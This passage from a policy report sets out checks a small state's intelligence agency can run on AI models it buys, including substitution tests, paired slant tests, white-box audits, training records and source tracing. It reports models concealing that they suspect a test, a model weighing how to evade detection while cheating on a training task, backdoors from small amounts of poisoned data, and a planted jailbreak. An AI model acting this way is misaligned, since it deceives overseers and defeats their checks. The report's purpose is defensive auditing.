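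The method works best for an open-weight model that another company hosts, because the buyer can run its own trusted copy. Such checks are worth doing because hosted models can differ from the originals. Bruckner cites a study by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers that did not fit Meta's original weights. If only the developer sells the model, the buyer can only compare the model's current answers with those recorded during testing. Bruckner also had to exclude models that always reason before they answer, including some companies' flagship models.

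A supplier that expects such a test can often evade it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried to use writing style to distinguish models from compressed copies of themselves, and were right about half the time, no better than guessing. They also describe a supplier that uses a substitute for only some requests, or recognises test questions and sends them to the genuine model. *API-TAIL* (2026), a newer method from TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses occasional substitution by looking for individual answers that would be unusual for the advertised model. But Ristea and Mavroudis argue that no test based on questions can defeat a supplier that has prepared for those questions.

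Hardware can provide stronger evidence. Under the scheme in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), a protected part of the supplier's computer fingerprints the weights at startup, then signs each answer together with that fingerprint, the user's input and the standing instructions. A user can verify that the tested model produced the answer and that nobody had added a hidden instruction. However, the supplier has to install and configure the system honestly, and Ristea and Mavroudis warn that it gives no protection against a supplier that controls the whole signing process.

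A mathematical proof that the right model produced an answer would avoid this reliance on the supplier's hardware, but generating one takes far too long. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) puts the time at hundreds to thousands of seconds per token (a word or part of a word) for models the size of Llama 2. At 200 seconds per token, proving a 500-token summary would take more than a day.

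### Controlling updates

An agency that has approved one version of a model will eventually want a better one. NCSC New Zealand recommends keeping a register of approved versions and testing each new version before anyone uses it. An agency that runs its own copy can do this fully. It keeps the old version in service while it gives both versions the same test questions and examines every large difference in their answers. It switches only when someone has approved the result, and keeps the old copy so that it can go back.

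A buyer of a hosted model needs the supplier to give notice of updates and to keep the old version available during testing. The buyer can write both requirements into the contract, but it still has to repeat some tests regularly in case the supplier makes an unannounced change. A pass shows only that the new version did well on the questions asked. During testing, analysts also go without the new version's improvements, including corrections to known faults.

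The agency should sometimes retest a model that has not changed, because researchers may have discovered a new kind of fault since the first test, or analysts may have begun using the model for more sensitive work. *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) compares this to how agencies periodically re-vet officers who hold a security clearance.

### Measuring slant with secret paired tests

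A paired test asks the same question twice with one detail changed, as Chupilkin did with the country supporting a policy. To turn this into a usable check, an agency would:

1. decide how large a difference it can accept and what it will do if the model exceeds that;
2. write pairs of questions from old cases, in the languages its analysts use;
3. submit them through the analysts' own account, in separate conversations and random order;
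4. ask for a reasoned assessment as well as a number;
5. compare the estimates, and have people who do not know which version they are reading look for omissions.

The number of pairs depends mainly on how small a slant the agency wants to find. Suppose the model gives the probability of an attack, from 0 to 100, in scenarios where the state massing troops is either an ally of the supplier state or a neutral country. Assume that the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 12 points, which the agency would have to estimate in a small trial. It wants an 80% chance of detecting an average slant of 3 points, and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no slant. The usual formula gives:

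pairs needed = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 12 ÷ 3)² ≈ 126

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Halving the slant to be detected quadruples the number of pairs needed, so detecting a 1-point slant would take about 1,130 pairs. A consistent slant of 15 points, as in the invented case of the two armoured brigades, would probably show up in fewer than ten.

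These pairs must come from 126 different scenarios. An agency that asked about one scenario 126 times would learn little about the wider subject. NIST, the American standards institute, argues in AI 800-3 that evaluations are more statistically valid when evaluators are explicit about the statistical model they use to analyse the results. This applies here because an agency that treats repeated questions as independent evidence will be too confident.

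A test of this size would miss a real 3-point slant about one time in five. If the measured average difference were exactly zero, the agency could be 95% confident that the true average was within about 2 points of zero. But an average can hide a large slant in a few scenarios, or two slants that cancel out.

Testing many topics at once also produces more false alarms. An agency that screened 1,000 topics at the 5% level would expect about 50 false alarms from a model with no slant. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of topics, which keeps the risk of even one false alarm across the whole screen to about 5%. The 1.96 in the formula then becomes 4.06, and each topic needs about 384 pairs. The whole screen would take 384,000 pairs, or 768,000 answers.

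Analysts could not write or read that many good scenarios, even though a computer can compare that many numerical estimates. A small agency would do better to choose the 20 topics where a wrong assessment would hurt it most. It would need about 239 pairs for each, or 4,780 in total, and could build many of them by changing names and dates in old reporting.

Keeping the questions secret is harder with a hosted model, because the supplier receives them all. The agency can spread them over several weeks of ordinary work and retire them after an important decision. If it runs the model on its own isolated computers, the supplier doesn't see the questions and the agency can reuse them.

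However, the model may recognise a test. Anthropic found significant rates of test awareness in Mythos 5, which the model did not always mention in its answers. Real reporting is less likely than an invented crisis to look like a test. The agency should avoid famous cases, since their outcomes may be in the model's training data, and include cases with known outcomes that never became public. These cases can also reveal an error that a paired test misses, such as underestimating the risk of attack equally for both countries.

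### Comparing models from several suppliers

Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy models from several developers and have staff check the models' work against each other. An analyst gives each model the same raw reports, without showing it the others' output. She records each model's main judgement and which reports it relied on. Where the models differ, she reads the original reports. This needs only ordinary access to the models, and it is one of the few ways to notice that a model has left something out.

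Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement, because different models can make the same mistake. If two models each overlook an important intercept in 20% of cases and their errors are independent, both will overlook it in only 4%. But if they learned the same habits from the same texts, both might overlook it in nearly 20%, and the second model would add almost no protection.

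Different models can have more training data in common than the public internet. Anthropic trained Fable and Mythos partly on "synthetic data generated by other models", but its account of the training data does not name those models. One product can also be a version of another. Bruckner could not tell the answers of Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, from those of an open-weight Qwen model, though he does not claim to know why. An agency that compared Palmyra with Qwen might mistake one opinion for two independent ones.

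A model may pass on traits through text that seems unrelated to them. Banerjee and Aarne describe experiments in which a "teacher" model with some trait generated innocuous data, and a "student" model trained on that data acquired the trait. The trait transferred only when both models came from the same base model. Two companies that both adapted the same open-weight model could therefore share a slant that neither had noticed.

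Agreement between such models is therefore weak confirmation, like the foreign services' agreement about Curveball. An agency can estimate how serious the problem is by testing its models on old cases with known outcomes and checking whether two models make the same error more often than they would if their errors were independent. If shared errors are common, the agency should replace one of the models or give more weight to analysts who have read the reports themselves.

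### Searching for hidden conditional behaviour

The rarer a hidden behaviour is, the more random prompts a tester needs to find it. If one test prompt in 100,000 would trigger it, the prompts are independent, and the tester would always recognise the result, then the chance of missing it after *n* prompts is (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% at about 300,000 prompts. A tester who tried only 10,000 would have less than a 10% chance of seeing the behaviour.

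Fable's invisible filter affected requests much more often. If an agency had tested 10,000 requests that resembled ordinary traffic, there would have been about a 95% chance that the filter affected at least one. The agency would still have had to notice that the answer was worse than the model could have given, perhaps by giving the same task to a comparable model.

Random testing will practically never find a secret trigger phrase. If the phrase were four words chosen at random from a list of 10,000, there would be 10 million billion possibilities. A tester trying a million a second, one per prompt, would need more than 300 years to try them all.

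The trigger has to appear in the agency's real work, so a supplier might choose something easier to guess, such as the name of a ministry, a date, or a place that matters only in a war. The agency can test for such triggers on a computer the supplier cannot reach, using its own vocabulary, including its unit names and report formats, but a pass rules out only the triggers the agency thought to test.

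A white-box audit can look for the behaviour without guessing the trigger. The auditor loads the weights on an isolated computer and records the model's internal activity while it answers many questions. She compares this activity with that of an earlier version or a clean original, if one exists, and looks for signs of a hidden aim, such as activity associated with a particular country where it has no obvious relevance. She then follows up each lead with new questions to test whether the suspected aim changes the model's answers.

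Graves describes a promising tool for this, Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, which translates a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Its translations suggested that Claude models suspected they were being tested more often than they admitted. In one case, the translation indicated that Mythos Preview was considering how to avoid detection while it cheated on a training task. An auditor who read only the model's answers might have missed this. But the translation is partial, and the buyer of a closed model has to rely on the supplier to run the tool and report the results honestly.

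Even with the weights, an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence, since auditors using the best tool in the AuditBench experiment found the planted behaviour only 58% of the time. The agency can also use software to monitor the model's inputs and outputs during daily use and refer anything unusual to a person.

### Establishing how the supplier trained the model

A buyer can ask for an AI *bill of materials*, a document listing the sources of the training data and the model's known limitations. The buyer should also ask which other models, if any, generated training data, which behaviors later training rewarded, and who approved each change. The answers can reveal an obvious problem, such as heavy use of one government's media, but they are only the supplier's account until someone checks them independently.

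Signed records can make that account harder to change later. *Sentry* (2025) describes a system that attaches signatures to models and datasets, so that recipients can check who signed them and whether anyone has altered them since. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes how a client can also recalculate parts of the training. The supplier records the model's state before and after each block of work. The client then repeats a block inside protected hardware and checks that the result matches, allowing for small numerical differences between machines. Because the supplier makes the original record, the client should choose blocks that the supplier cannot predict.

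Such records are hard to keep for the largest models. Banerjee and Aarne note that a full history might include the weights before and after every training step, the data, and the random numbers used, which would require enormous storage. Auditors also struggle to repeat a large training run exactly. Current public documents provide far less detail. The 319-page Anthropic document covers the training data and process in a few short paragraphs.

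A complete record could still hide a small amount of harmful data. Banerjee and Aarne cite experiments in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor in models of several sizes. They imagine a larger model trained on 100 trillion tokens, with a filter that removes 99.9% of malicious text. An attacker would have to plant about 287 million tokens for enough to get past the filter, which is less than 0.0003% of the total. The calculation assumes that the results for smaller models also apply to a model hundreds of times larger.

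The supplier may not know about such data. In 2025 a security researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek later used to train R1, which let users bypass the model's safeguards. A buyer who verified all of DeepSeek's records would have confirmed that the text was in the training data without learning what it did.

### Tracing an assessment to raw reporting

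An agency can check the finished assessment even if it learns nothing about the model's training. To do so, it needs a record that connects each claim to the reporting behind it:

1. The agency gives every raw report a permanent number and a file fingerprint.
2. The model attaches report numbers to each factual claim it writes.
3. The agency's software saves the model's version, its instructions, all the reports it received and its full answer.
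4. The analyst's later changes go into the same record.
5. A reviewer opens the originals and checks whether they support the claims, with a linguist reading any that are in another language.

The reviewer should check every claim behind a key judgement and a random sample of the rest. If she checks 60 randomly chosen claims and finds no errors, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the claims are wrong. She should also read a sample of the reports the model received but did not cite, in case it left out something important.

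This record is even more valuable if the agency later loses confidence in the model. Graves argues that if officials discovered after six months that an AI had distorted a stream of analysis, they would need to know which judgements to reopen. Even if the supplier corrects its model, it cannot recall an estimate that a minister has already used. The CIA had no such record when it withdrew Curveball's reports.

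All of this depends on the agency's own systems, so it does not require the supplier's agreement. But tracing cannot show that a raw report is true, and it gives limited protection against framing.

### Writing regular assessments without AI

An agency should regularly have some assessments written without AI, both to check the model and to keep its analysts in practice. It might choose one question in ten at random. One team answers each chosen question with the model's help, while another works from the same raw reports with no AI translations, captions or summaries. The second team records its judgement before seeing the first team's work. The agency then compares the conclusions, the evidence each team used and the time each took, and scores both teams' conclusions when the outcome is known.

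This comparison is independent of any supplier's training data, but it produces few results. An agency that wrote ten assessments a month would get 12 comparisons a year. If the differences varied as much as in the example above, it would need more than ten years to collect the 126 pairs required to find a 3-point slant. The comparison can reveal a large slant or a report that the model keeps missing. To find a smaller slant, the agency needs the paired tests.

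The unaided team's speed also shows how the agency might cope with a cut-off. One day without the model is too short to test this, because staff can postpone a day's work. A full week would show how quickly untranslated intercepts pile up and whether the fallback model can handle the most urgent ones. The agency should include its newer analysts in the exercise.

NCSC New Zealand advises buyers to consider putting continuity requirements and audit rights into their contracts. These terms help when a supplier has a commercial reason to end a service, but they would not have kept Fable running in June 2026, when the US government prohibited its export. Even a successful practice cut-off leaves some doubt, because a real one could last for months and begin during a crisis.

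### What a small state can check now

The table brings the checks together with the access they need. "Ordinary use" means the same access that any paying customer has.

| Risk | Check | Access needed | Doubt that remains after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone changes a model the agency runs | Fingerprints of the weights, software and instructions | The files | Whether the original files were safe |
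| A host substitutes another model | Repeated one-word questions; signed answers from protected hardware | Ordinary use and a trusted copy; the supplier's cooperation for signatures | Substitution designed to pass; dishonest hardware set-up |
| An update changes the model's behaviour | Old and new versions side by side | A local copy, or a supplier that keeps the old version available | Changes outside the test questions |
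| Slant or omission | Secret paired tests; old cases with known outcomes; several suppliers' models | Ordinary use, through the analysts' account | Untested subjects; errors that the models share |
| Hidden conditional behaviour | Tests using the agency's own vocabulary; white-box audit | The weights, and ideally the training data and a clean copy | Triggers nobody guessed; behaviour the tools miss |
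| Harmful or unknown training | Signed data records; recalculation of some training steps | The supplier's confidential records | Small amounts of harmful data; incomplete records |
| Unsupported claims | Numbered sources, saved inputs and review of the originals | The agency's own systems | False reporting; misleading emphasis |
| Cut-off or lost skills | Regular assessments without AI; a week on the fallback | The agency's own staff and computers | A longer outage or a crisis |

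A small state can already trace claims to their sources, write some assessments without AI, compare suppliers and run paired tests on its most important subjects. If it runs an open-weight model on its own computers, it can also fingerprint the files and control every update. These checks would probably take a few technical staff, and analysts and linguists who know the old cases well enough to write good test questions.

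A small state can save some effort by using other governments' tests. NIST lists 2026 evaluations of several Chinese models, including Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, and an agreement to help American federal agencies evaluate AI before buying it. But another government may not test the subjects or languages that matter to a small state, and it has little reason to look for a slant in its own favour. Published test questions also lose much of their value because suppliers can prepare for them.

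White-box audits of open-weight models are possible now, but a small state would probably need to share the cost and the specialists with others. It is unlikely to get a full training history or hardware-signed answers unless the supplier already offers them, although several states buying together might have enough influence to ask for them.

If money is short, the agency should begin with source tracing and unaided assessments. It can start them before choosing a supplier, and they remain useful even if its tests of the model turn out to be wrong.
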